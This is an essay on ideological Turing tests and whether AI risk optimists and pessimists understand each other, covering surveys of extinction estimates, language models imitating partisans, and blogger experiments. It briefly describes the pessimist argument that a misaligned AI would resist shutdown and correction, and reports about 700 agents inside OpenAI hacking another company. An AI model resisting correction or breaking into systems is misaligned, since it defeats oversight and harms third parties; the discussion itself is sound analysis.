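# Ideological Turing tests as a check on understanding between AI risk optimists and pessimists

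## The ideological Turing test and the dispute over AI risk

In an ideological Turing test, a person states a view they reject, and people who hold that view judge whether the statement is genuine or acceptable. The name comes from Alan Turing's test for machines, which a computer passes if a human judge who converses with it and with a real person cannot reliably tell them apart. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological version in June 2011, during a debate over whether American liberals or their opponents understood the other side better. The dispute over whether artificial intelligence will be catastrophic for humanity suits such a test because well-informed people have argued about it for years and still disagree strongly.

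### Krugman's claim and Caplan's wager

The quarrel began with Paul Krugman, a Nobel-winning economist and newspaper columnist. In the interview *Books that Inspired a Liberal Economist*, Sophie Roell asked him whether liberals felt so sure of being right that they no longer paid much attention to conservative arguments. Krugman replied that, in his experience, a liberal or a "saltwater" economist (roughly, one who accepts Keynes's case for government spending in a slump) can explain coherently what someone on the other side would say, "because people like me actually do listen". He said that fierce anti-Keynesians, by contrast, cannot explain a Keynesian argument, and that conservatives who try to say what liberals want make odd claims, such as that liberals want everybody on trains because train travel makes people more open to collectivism.

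Caplan, a libertarian, replied on the economics site Econlib on 20 June 2011. He thought Krugman was congratulating himself and had the facts wrong, but he agreed that the ability to state an opposing view is a symptom of "objectivity and wisdom", and he proposed a way to measure it. In the first half of the test, Caplan joins five randomly chosen liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room. Liberal readers question the six for an hour and then vote on who is not really a liberal. In the second half, Krugman joins five libertarians with doctorates, and libertarian readers question that group and vote. Whoever fools more voters wins.

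The judges hold the view being imitated, because a caricature of it may fool outsiders who share that caricature. One reader of Caplan's post suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool liberals far more easily than conservatives. The five genuine holders supply a baseline, since judges will sometimes mistake a real liberal for the imitator. If each judge guessed at random, the imitator would get about one vote in six. An hour of live questions makes a memorised speech useless. The test is also blind, so the judges do not know which of the six is the imitator. The first people to try the idea did so within days, but they broke this last condition by signing their names, as a reader on Econlib (2011) promptly complained.

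Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman, and wrote that any libertarian with a doctorate from a top-ten social science programme would too. Because the bet was comparative, he could win even if most liberal voters saw through him, as long as even more libertarians saw through Krugman. He thought his training gave him the advantage. "We learn his worldview as part of the curriculum", he wrote, whereas Krugman would have to learn libertarianism in his spare time. By Caplan's account, an economics doctorate at Princeton in the 1990s required a basic grasp of Keynesian macroeconomics and of the arguments about market failure, but students could easily finish it without learning how a libertarian differs from a conservative.

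The next day, the blog Facts and Other Stubborn Things objected in *On all this Krugman Hubub* (2011) that Krugman had contrasted liberals with conservatives, and that libertarianism is a political position, not a theory of economics. If so, a libertarian's success in the chat room would not count against Krugman's claim about conservatives. Caplan had already said that a fair test should compare intellectuals with intellectuals, and people from the same field, since Ayn Rand's failure to explain Keynes would be no more telling than Krugman's failure to explain the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick.

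A reader of the post suggested that people with minority views may have an advantage because they are constantly exposed to the majority's views. The reader, an American Jew, was sure he could pass for a Christian far better than his Christian friends could pass for Jews. Caplan's argument from the curriculum relies on the same reasoning. If it is correct, a good score may reflect how much a person has had to listen to the other side rather than how open-minded they were.

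### Older rules, and three ways to run the test

The idea behind the test is much older than its name. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Even if his reasons are good and nobody has refuted them, Mill argued, he has no ground for preferring either opinion unless he also knows the reasons on the other side. Without them he should suspend judgment, and if he takes a side anyway, he is following authority or his own inclination. Mill thought such a person had to hear the opposing arguments from people who believe them and defend them in earnest, not just from a teacher's summary.

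The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a similar idea as a rule for critics, and credited it to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. According to The Marginalian (2014), Dennett wanted critics to begin by restating their target's position so clearly and fairly that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, remarked that writers almost never follow the rule and that it is often not worth the effort. He still valued it because, as an outsider, he often has to assess a debate quickly.

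Mill, Dennett and Caplan ask for different things, and later researchers have built on the differences. Caplan's version is *blind imitation*, in which the imitator tries to pass for someone who really holds the view. Anything can give them away, including their vocabulary, their tone and what they choose to be indignant about.

With *agreement ratings*, judges rate how strongly they agree with a reason and don't have to identify imitators. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited people on both sides of three British controversies (veganism, Brexit and the Covid-19 vaccines) and asked each to write three reasons that someone on the other side might give. People who held that position then rated their agreement with each reason. An imitator passes if these raters agree with the imitator's reasons at least as much as with reasons from their own side. This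 method removes most of the penalty for getting the tone wrong, but it may also favour safe, familiar reasons over the ones that persuaded people in the first place.

In an open *restatement*, which derives from Dennett's rule, one person tells another, "This is what I take you to believe", and the other approves or corrects the summary. There is no deception and usually no comparison group, so the verdict may partly reflect courtesy or stubbornness. But the opponent can explain what is wrong with the summary, which a vote would not reveal.

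Steelmanning, which is related to all three, means building the strongest case one can for a position, whether or not its holders would argue that way. A steelman can be better than anything those holders say, but this would be a handicap in Caplan's chat room. Liberal voters might well single out as the impostor the one contestant whose liberalism rests on an argument they have never heard a liberal use.

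### What AI risk optimists and pessimists believe

AI risk pessimists think there is a serious chance that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity, while optimists think this is unlikely. No agreed percentage separates the two groups, though people in the field often share estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures from 0% for the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, through about 50% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Such estimates are hard to compare because they refer to different events and time spans. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times, reports that in September 2026 Hinton called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone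 within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

Pessimists point out that companies are trying to build systems that exceed people at most intellectual work, and are letting those systems do more without supervision. Engineers train these systems rather than designing their reasoning piece by piece, so nobody can simply inspect a system's aims or be sure that they will remain what its makers intended. Almost any aim is easier to achieve if the system stays switched on, so systems with different aims would tend to share sub-goals such as avoiding shutdown. Pessimists call this tendency *instrumental convergence*, and it requires neither malice nor consciousness. A system with a slightly wrong aim would therefore have reason to resist correction, and if it were also more capable than its overseers, they might lose control of it permanently.

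Confidence in this argument varies widely among pessimists. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares hold that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The researcher Paul Christiano speaks of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

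Optimists doubt various links in this chain. The fullest record of their reasons is Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Many of them regarded AI as a software tool that has no goals or drives of its own and that people can switch off if it misbehaves. One respondent wrote that intelligence and autonomy are separate, and that language models have no motives of their own. Others doubted that present methods can lead to human-level AI at all (only 27% agreed that they can), or objected to extrapolating from current trends, since trends flatten. Several thought talk of rogue machines distracts from harms they consider more real, such as companies using AI unethically, automation widening inequality, and fake news eroding a shared view of the world. In *Stop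 trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) argues that no data support the numerical estimates of extinction risk.

Some of these answers, such as that AI systems are passive, were easier to defend before the summer of 2026, when, as the Los Angeles Times recounts, a swarm of about 700 agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. Optimists now have to explain why systems that act this way will remain controllable. Pessimists are also misunderstood, according to one of Field's respondents, who said the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models.

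Field found that the beliefs clustered into two outlooks, which see AI as either a "controllable tool" or an "uncontrollable agent". On a five-point scale, safety researchers rated the statement that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI 1.29 on average, while academics rated it 2.93. But the sample included only about ten safety researchers (9%), most of them from a single fellowship programme. The optimists were not dismissive of the risks. Although 43% of all respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them.

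Larger surveys also show a wide spread. In September 2026, the research group AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey of machine-learning researchers, who had answered in December 2024. The 1,580 respondents put the chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median a year earlier was 5%. Hanania gives the quartiles for December 2024 as 1%, 10% and 25% in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, and takes them to mean that the field cannot agree on anything. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and the group thinks its sample probably underweights researchers at the leading AI companies.

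The camps also overlap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Someone who expects AI to go well on balance may therefore be a pessimist about AI risk.

Part of the disagreement concerns how fast AI will improve. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within some five-year period before 2100. The median answer, given in its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that speed matters because faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They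 disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could reach that scale. That question may be a crux, meaning that its answer would change someone's view on the main dispute.

### Two readings of immersion

Some people on both sides have had long and heavy exposure to one body of reasoning and to the people who advance it. This immersion may produce insight, so that they understand the reasons on both sides and their confidence responds to those reasons. It may instead produce entrenchment, in which their confidence has stopped responding to reasons, however well they know them.

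Field's results fit either reading. Respondents who were more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature, which favours the first reading. However, the correlation is weak (−0.23, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers), and it would be equally expected if people pick up a group's confidence along with its vocabulary. Field also had respondents read a short passage, either a warning about advanced technology or a mainstream news story that did not discuss catastrophe. Neither passage changed their views much. Field tentatively suggests that their outlooks may have become fixed, but five minutes of reading is a poor test of what years of argument might do.

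Worried people may also seek out the arguments because they are already worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a discussion at Harvard, audience members gave extinction or severe disempowerment an average probability of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in the 2023 survey. The organisers attributed the gap partly to self-selection. Pessimism among people immersed in the arguments is therefore weak evidence that immersion made them pessimistic, through insight or otherwise.

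Asking such people whether they have considered the other side will not help, since both the insightful and the entrenched can answer as Krugman answered Roell, that they listen to the other side and think it is wrong. An ideological Turing test lets opponents check that claim. For example, a pessimist of ten years' standing could pose as an optimist among five real ones while other optimists ask the questions. A pessimist who can only say that AI is just a tool and that progress is good has learned only the pessimists' side of the case. If the questioners cannot pick the pessimist out, he or she has at least learned how optimists talk, and perhaps why they believe what they do. The same test would suit an optimistic engineer who has spent a career among like-minded colleagues.

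Caplan's reasoning about the curriculum suggests that optimists and pessimists might not start the test on equal terms. A pessimist who trains in machine learning meets the field's ordinary assumptions in every course, while 63% of Field's respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. If the pessimist won, it might be because of what those courses teach.

The hope is that entrenched people will fail where insightful people pass. This is most plausible for the people Mill described, who place unbounded reliance on opinions "shared by all who surround them". They have rarely heard the other side argued in earnest, and questioning should reveal this. It is less plausible for someone who knows the opposing reasons by heart but long ago stopped weighing them, because an imitator can spend an hour in the chat room without weighing anything. Voters directly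 judge only whether a person can imitate a view, which is a separate question from whether they understand it or whether their rejection of it responds to reasons.

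## What a pass can and cannot prove

Inferring insight from a chat-room vote takes three steps. The first goes from the judges' failure to pick the person out to the person's ability to imitate the view, the second from imitating the view to understanding it, and the third from understanding it to rejecting it in response to the reasons for and against. Each step has exceptions in both directions, so some people will pass without insight and others will fail despite having it.

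### Fooling the judges

A pass is evidence of skill only if the judges can tell a bad imitation from the real thing, since judges who guess at random will let almost anybody through. Jones and Bergen (2025) faced this problem when they tested machines in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Their judges exchanged text messages with a person and a computer program simultaneously for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. One program was ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which judges took for the human in 23% of its games. Guessing would have produced 50%, so the judges could evidently spot a weak imitator. Anyone running an ideological Turing test could check the judges in the same way, by including a deliberately crude imitation. ELIZA's results also show that a program can sometimes win without understanding anything.

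A capable imitator can fail for reasons that have little to do with skill. When the law professor Ilya Somin posed as a liberal, his readers knew he was a libertarian. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), he blamed his poor result partly on their knowing his views and partly on leaving out the other side's aggressive rhetoric.

People can mistake someone who sincerely holds a view for an impostor. David Friedman recalled on Econlib that in 1964, as a Harvard undergraduate, he defended the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater to a friendly stranger. On one issue after another, the stranger had clearly never heard Friedman's argument and had no immediate answer. He finally asked, tentatively, whether Friedman was defending these positions as a joke. A Goldwater supporter might have recognised the arguments, which is another reason to have people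 who hold a view do the judging.

### Imitation without understanding

The economist Noah Smith argued on his blog Noahpinion in 2014 that people can pass an ideological Turing test with "Chinese Room tactics". In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a man in a room who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, and he seems to the people outside to understand the language. Smith argued that ideologies are especially open to this trick because, unlike general intelligence, an ideology has a limited stock of questions and answers that a patient person can memorise.

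Smith's example was Austrian economics, which derives economic laws from the axiom that humans act. If a judge asked why we must accept the axiom, Smith would reply that denying it is itself an action, so the denial contradicts itself. He had copied this answer from the website of the Mises Institute, which promotes the school, and he admitted that it made no sense to him. But he thought that if he reworded it to sound spontaneous, an Austrian judge might well prefer him to a sincere Austrian who had studied the website less carefully.

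Smith also cited the physicist Alan Sokal, who got a nonsensical paper into a journal of cultural studies without knowing the field. This case is weaker. One of Smith's readers pointed out that the editors said they were interested in the paper because Sokal was a physicist, and would have rejected it from someone in the humanities. If they were telling the truth, Sokal had passed as a friendly outsider rather than as one of them.

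Another reader objected that students can memorise exam answers too, yet schools still use exams. Someone else said mathematics professors deal with this by changing a question enough that only a student with some deeper understanding can answer it. A judge can do the same in Caplan's hour of live questions, but not with an essay written in advance. For instance, the judge could ask an entrant posing as an AI risk optimist what discovery would start to worry them, or how an incident reported that morning bears on their view.

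Another of Smith's readers argued, to the contrary, that reciting an ideology convincingly enough amounts to understanding it, because there is nothing more to understand. Smith gave a good answer in an update to his post. If passing is what we mean by understanding, then someone who passes and then announces that he never understood a word must be wrong about himself. Smith also wondered what it would mean to understand a logically incoherent ideology, as he suspected parts of some ideologies are incoherent.

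Smith also complained that people rarely run a proper test, since it requires anonymity and several people who really hold the view, vetted by someone independent. Instead they tell an opponent "I bet you couldn't pass", which he thought was usually a way of insisting that the opponent adopt their terms and premises. He still thought it was worthwhile for people to try hard to understand their opponents in order to pass a hypothetical test.

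Another comment on Smith's post was that a UFO enthusiast can pass for a sceptic by saying there has never been any good evidence, whereas a sceptic posing as an enthusiast has to learn a whole set of arbitrary but consistent explanations. The dispute over AI risk may be similarly lopsided. "Nothing I have seen persuades me" is a good answer for an optimist, while the pessimists' argument has several steps and its own vocabulary. If pessimists were better at posing as optimists than the reverse, it might only mean that they had the easier task.

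### Understanding without imitation

A successful mimic may still lack understanding in the sense the philosopher Michael Hannon describes in *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy* (2020). Understanding people in this sense means re-enacting their thinking by imagining that we have their beliefs and desires and temporarily setting aside our own. To understand why a man called Harris voted for Donald Trump, we have to find out what Harris thought desirable about doing so and see how it looked good from his point of view. We can do this without agreeing with him, and even if he was wrong. By this standard Smith did not understand the Austrians, because he could repeat what they say about the axiom but could not see why anyone would find it compelling.

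Hannon regards Caplan's test, which he renames the "political turing test", as a useful but imperfect check for this kind of understanding. A Democrat who says that Republicans voted for Trump because they are stupid would fail it. Hannon would let a neutral judge, or perhaps an adversary, decide, which is a looser rule than Caplan's requirement that the judges hold the view in question.

A person can also understand a view and still fail. One of Caplan's readers on Econlib, a socialist before he became a libertarian, expected no difficulty in giving the socialist arguments but thought he would have trouble "selling" them now that he no longer believed them. Another reader argued there that this should not count, because Caplan was asking only about understanding, whereas Turing wanted to know whether a machine could have feelings at all, so a convincing show of feeling mattered in his test.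 That describes Caplan's purpose fairly, although he did say that those who pass can state opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents", and nobody can make voters in a chat room ignore a lack of conviction.

Hannon adds that some lives may differ so much from our own that we cannot imagine them. He also accepts the philosopher Hilary Kornblith's point that people do not always know why they believe what they do and may offer a rationalisation instead. An imitator who repeats the rationalisation will then pass the test, while one who has worked out the real motive will fail by mentioning it. For example, a pessimist might suspect that an engineer is optimistic partly because of her salary. Whether or not this is true, the pessimist would lose votes by giving it as a reason for optimism.

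### Language models as imitators

Anyone can now produce a fluent imitation with a language model. A person can copy out the model's answer without understanding it, so the disagreement about whether models understand what they write hardly matters for the test. Copying an answer requires even less than Smith had to do, since he had to find his Austrian paragraph and reword it.

When Jones and Bergen told OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the strongest program in their experiment, to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, judges took it for the human in 73% of its games. Without that persona, the figure was 36%. The persona changed how the model came across without making it better informed or better at reasoning. Judges cited linguistic style and the flow of conversation far more often than knowledge or reasoning, and they made small talk in 61% of games. The judges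 who did best said something strange to see how the other party would react, or tried known tricks for derailing a chatbot.

Newer work suggests that testing a model on a less familiar culture does little to help judges identify it. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the researchers expected a model to struggle with Finnish language and customs, but judges identified it correctly in only 17 of 36 games, with 16 wrong answers and three undecided.

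The evidence that models can pass for partisans is more mixed than the evidence that they can pass for people. *Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. Telling a model to take a left-wing or right-wing position mostly had little effect. Showing it four other political questions with partisan answers worked much better, and the larger and newer models then gave answers that leaned the same way, especially on economics. However, when the questions were reversed so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models' answers shifted in unexpected ways, so the models may have been responding partly to the form of the questionnaire. Yes-or-no answers also show only whether a model can predict a side's positions, not whether it can argue for them as that side would.

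*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) found similarly mixed results. Models playing individual members predicted the political groups' positions on a wide range of topics, but they were less convincing as members whose views were far from the models' own leanings, which earlier studies had placed left of centre.

When models write freely, they tend to exaggerate. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) reports that models simulating social media users in political debate overused partisan hashtags, emojis and emotionally charged phrases, and were more hostile than the real users. They caricatured both sides, but the right more than the left, and giving them more information about a user may make this worse. Similarly, *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models became more polarised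 in which messages they endorsed when given partisan roles, particularly when the messages used persuasion techniques.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) offers a clue to how this might happen. Using more than 190,000 tweets by American legislators, Tam found a single direction in one model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one tweet from each party, a score along this direction ranks the pair correctly about 94% of the time. Strengthening or removing the component along this direction while the model was writing systematically shifted its output. This kind of intervention can make a model's writing more partisan, but not necessarily more authentic.

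At least one developer has made passing the ideological Turing test an explicit goal. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should be able to pass it by describing each side's views in ways that side "would recognize and support". The published evaluation instead gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives and compared the depth, engagement and evidence in the two replies. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and Llama 4 66%. Another Claude model graded the replies and agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92% of a sample, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. The high agreement suggests that the grading was consistent, but finding out whether conservatives would recognise the conservative replies as their own would require asking them.

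These studies suggest that a pass on an unsupervised written test shows little more than access to a good model, since an entrant can ask one for an optimist's case against AI catastrophe and submit the result. People who really hold the view may catch a careless entrant because models exaggerate it, and an entrant would need some understanding of the view to remove the exaggeration. But models are improving, so organisers should not rely on this flaw to catch cheating. Live questions in a chat room are no longer enough either, because an entrant can relay them to a model in another window. The organisers would have to watch entrants or question them face to face. Written tests from before chatbots became widely available do not have this problem.

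### From understanding to insight

Someone who understands a view may still give its reasons no weight. Hannon cites Dan Kahan, who studies how values shape beliefs about risk, for the finding that reasons rarely persuade people on issues that threaten their core values or identity. The same people readily accept the evidence about antibiotics or drink-driving. An AI risk optimist or pessimist who feels threatened in this way could explain the other side's case perfectly and still be unmoved by it.

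It is less obvious whether people need to understand a view before they can reasonably reject it. Two writers on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a regular subject, have argued over a closely related question. In July 2022 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*. He thought people in an argument should mostly try to learn about the subject, look for cruxes and pass each other's ideological Turing tests. He counted people as passing if they described the other person's beliefs and reasoning correctly, whether or not they imitated that person's jargon or speech patterns.

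Bensinger considered steelmanning useful only occasionally. He argued that what someone believes is a question of fact, and that replacing their belief with a better one makes it harder to notice their mistakes and to understand what they do. In support, he quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought steelmanning was for when you have heard only a weak version of an argument, such as the media's version of the case about advanced AI, and want to avoid dismissing the real one. He also quoted Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who complained that steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resemble his actual views.

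Zack Davis took the opposite position in January 2024, in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*. He wrote that he usually wants to know about the world, not about what other people believe about it. He could not pass as a believer in Islam or extrasensory perception, but he already has strong reasons to doubt that God or such powers exist, and he lacks the time to learn why others think they do. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass a test before they criticise him, since that would make it harder for them to tell him about his errors. If he can see how to repair a faulty criticism, he would rather answer the repaired version, because he might learn something. He noted that programmers do this all the time when they improve a colleague's suggested change as they accept it.

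Davis still saw some use for the test. He would be alarmed if a debate with a believer left him no better at stating the believer's view, and he would ask an opponent who kept distorting his position to repeat it back. He also admitted that people who think they are strengthening an argument sometimes make it worse.

One of Davis's readers asked how anybody could strengthen an idea they did not understand. Davis conceded that someone who would do very badly on the test should just say "I don't get it", but added that understanding comes in degrees and that people can often learn from a comment they could not have written. Another reader explained how trying to strengthen someone's position can go wrong. Suppose the position rests on five arguments. The speaker leaves out one because it seems obvious and two because they are too intricate, and states the other two imperfectly. A listener who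 tries to improve those two without seeing how they fit with the missing three may end up with something weaker than what the speaker had in mind.

In a comment on Bensinger's post, one person described the reverse situation. During a discussion, they could pass their opponent's test "pretty well" but could not steelman the opponent's view, and they felt that this prevented them from understanding it. This is only one person's impression, but they could say what an opponent would say and still sensed that something was missing. A reply to *In favor of steelmanning* (2023) compared the choice between the two approaches to balancing on a skateboard. Its writer held that a person who attends only to what the other side actually thinks, or only to similar but better arguments, will miss something, and that deciding in advance which way to lean doesn't help.

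Bensinger's advice is better for judging whether someone understands a rival view of AI risk, because even an excellent steelman may resemble nothing the other camp believes. Davis's position is stronger when the question is whether the person is right to reject that view. A pessimist who can pass for one of today's optimists has only dealt with the arguments that today's optimists give. According to another comment on Bensinger's post, those arguments may be underdeveloped, because people who find the first arguments for AI risk implausible tend to stop reading. The sceptics may therefore include many reasonable people who have never had to sharpen their objections. The commenter suggested strengthening those objections for them, or paying reasonable sceptics to engage with the arguments in depth.

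Davis's treatment of extrasensory perception, however, does not carry over to AI risk. One of Caplan's readers on Econlib defended the same shortcut by saying that he could reject a proof that one equals five without finding the line where the author divided by zero. He then applied this rule to communism and global warming. Another reader replied that he used to dismiss conservatism and libertarianism as obviously wrong, and changed his views only when he gave up that habit. The shortcut is safe when the conclusion is certainly false. Neither camp on AI risk can show that the other's conclusion is certainly false, so each needs to consider the other's reasons.

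### Views that people can explain and still reject

Caplan thought the test could help judge the truth of a view as well as the wisdom of the people who discuss it. He wrote that a position is less likely to be correct if someone can explain it correctly and still disagree, and more likely to be correct if learning to explain it leads almost automatically to agreement. He gave free trade as an example of the second case. He acknowledged that this criterion was imperfect, especially for highly idiosyncratic views.

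Caplan's claim has some merit. People who reject a view they cannot explain may be rejecting something else, so their opinion of it is worth little. Those who can explain it have at least had the chance to see its merits. But their rejection is evidence against the view only if people like them reject false views more often than true ones. Entrenched people would reject the view whether or not it was true, so their rejection is not evidence against it, however well they explain it. Caplan's claim therefore depends on people being able to tell true views from false ones, and passing the test does not guarantee that they can.

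Selection effects could undermine the other half of his claim. If people who find an argument plausible keep studying it and the rest drop out, nearly everyone who can explain it will agree with it, whether or not it is right. Free trade is less prone to this problem because economics students have to learn the argument for it. Few people have to study the case for AI catastrophe, so if most of those who can explain it in detail also believe it, that may be because people who found it implausible stopped studying it.

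A pass is harder to interpret when both sides can pass. One of Caplan's readers mentioned the novelist Ken MacLeod, a self-declared Trotskyite whose libertarian characters argue so convincingly that a libertarian society has twice given him its annual award. By Caplan's rule, MacLeod is a small piece of evidence against libertarianism. But by the same rule, the former socialist among Caplan's readers, who was confident he could still argue for socialism, is a small piece of evidence against socialism.

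If AI risk optimists and pessimists could all explain each other's views, the rule would likewise count against both views. But the views are nearly opposites, so they cannot both become less likely. If the two groups were equally large and equally good at weighing reasons, their rejections would roughly cancel out. The exception is when the two sides hold extreme views, such as a 0% and a near-100% chance of catastrophe. Informed people could then reject both, and an estimate in between would become more likely.

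If both sides passed, the result would still be useful, because it would be unlikely that they disagree merely because one side has never heard the other's arguments. They might be weighing the same evidence differently or relying on intuitions that neither has put into words, or one or both might be entrenched. To find out which, they would have to look for cruxes, the questions whose answers should change someone's view, and see whether anyone's confidence moves when one is answered.

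### How much a pass should change our minds

Even an unreliable test can provide some evidence, and an invented example shows how much. Suppose 200 people have long been immersed in the arguments about AI risk, and 100 of them have insight while the other 100 are entrenched. Each tries to pass for a member of the other camp. The insightful people pass 80% of the time and the entrenched people 60%.

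Suppose 100 insightful and 100 entrenched people take the test, and 80 of the insightful and 60 of the entrenched pass. If we know only that someone passed, the probability that they are insightful is 80 out of 140, or 57%, up from 50% before the test. Of the 60 people who fail, 20 are insightful, so a failure lowers the probability to 33%.

A failure is more informative than a pass here because most people in both groups pass, while entrenched people are twice as likely as insightful people to fail. In general, if the two groups are equally large, and insightful people pass at rate *a* and entrenched people at a lower rate *b*, the probability that someone is insightful is *a* / (*a* + *b*) after a pass and (1 − *a*) / (2 − *a* − *b*) after a failure. A failure moves this probability further from 50% than a pass does whenever *a* and *b* add up to more than 100%. If they add up to less,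 because the test is hard and most people fail, a pass is more informative.

| Insightful people who pass | Entrenched people who pass | Probability of insight after a pass | Probability of insight after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 40% | 20% | 67% | 43% |
| 60% | 80% | 43% | 67% |

Making the test harder improves it only if the added difficulty affects the entrenched more than others. If the pass rates fell to 40% and 30%, a pass would again yield 57%, and we would learn less from a failure than before. Questions about unfamiliar cases might affect the entrenched more, because memorised answers would not fit them. Stricter demands on tone and vocabulary would probably just eliminate more people who understand the view but cannot sound like its holders.

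In the last row of the table, contrary to the usual assumption, the entrenched are better imitators than the insightful, so a pass is evidence against insight. This could happen if the entrenched had spent more years arguing with opponents and had learned all the standard replies. Experiments such as Brand and colleagues' measure how often imitators pass. But to fill in a table like this for real people, a researcher would first have to sort them into insightful and entrenched by some means other than the test.

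## Blind tests run by bloggers and forum members

The first people to attempt the test were bloggers. Like many people who argue about AI risk, they wrote well and had debated their subject for years. Caplan posed as a conservative on his blog. One reader told him he had succeeded. Another thought he sounded more like a middle-of-the-road American who leaned left. She thought his argument might win over some libertarians but that nobody with conservative values on illegal drugs would make it, in which case he had written a steelman for people like himself.

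The economist Brad DeLong, a liberal, set out Robert Nozick's case for libertarianism in 14 steps. One reader objected that nine of the steps contained claims Nozick never made, and another thought DeLong was just making fun of Nozick.

Ilya Somin did no better as a liberal. In his post at The Volokh Conspiracy, he blamed his choice of material, as well as the missing rhetoric and the readers who knew his real views. He had picked issues on which he thought the left had a fairly strong case, and wrote about absolute poverty rather than inequality because he found that argument better. The liberal he played also accepted mainstream economics and judged policies largely by their consequences, as Somin does, although many liberals do neither. The physicist Sean Carroll thought Somin did "okay", but wrote in *The Atheism/Religion Turing Test* that Somin's liberal sometimes seemed more interested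 in disputing libertarianism than in making a positive case.

Somin advised future entrants to specify which kind of opponent they are imitating. An AI risk optimist would have to do the same, since a pessimist who thinks extinction is nearly certain argues differently from one who puts the chance at 10%.

### Atheists and Christians

Leah Libresco, an atheist who blogged about religion, ran a blind test in July 2011. Her 15 entrants were eight Christians, six atheists (including herself) and Alex, who identified as both. Each wrote one set of answers as an atheist and another as a Christian. The atheist questions, shown in *[Turing] Atheist Answer #1*, covered the entrant's best reason for being an atheist, what evidence would make them believe in God, what they appeal to in moral disputes, and why religion has lasted. The Christian questions covered the best reason for being a Christian,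 what would end the entrant's belief, why Christianity has a better claim to truth than other religions, and how the entrant reads the Bible.

Readers rated every entry as atheist, leaning atheist, leaning Christian or Christian, which Leah Libresco scored from 0 to 3. An entry in the atheist round passed if its average was below 1, and an entry in the Christian round passed if its average was above 2. Three of the eight Christians passed as atheists. The best, Kat, convinced 94% of the atheist judges, while Libresco, the most convincing real atheist, convinced 71%. Only Kat and Libresco passed the Christian round, according to Libresco's *Christian Round Winners*. Kat, who was answering honestly, convinced 76% of the Christian judges. Libresco, who was pretending, convinced 78%, although Kat's average rating was slightly higher.

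This pass rule was too strict, since five of the six real atheists and seven of the eight real Christians failed it. Comparing imitators with people who really held the view is more informative. The table gives the average share of judges who thought an entry was genuine or probably genuine, leaving out Alex.

| Entries | Judges | Genuine holders | Imitators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheist | 1,133 atheists | 56% | 62% |
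| Christian | 93 Christians | 59% | 49% |
| Christian | 85 atheists | 53% | 55% |

Christians were slightly better at sounding like atheists than the atheists were. Christian judges could tell real Christians from impostors to some extent, but atheists judging the same entries could not. This supports Caplan's rule that the judges should hold the view being imitated.

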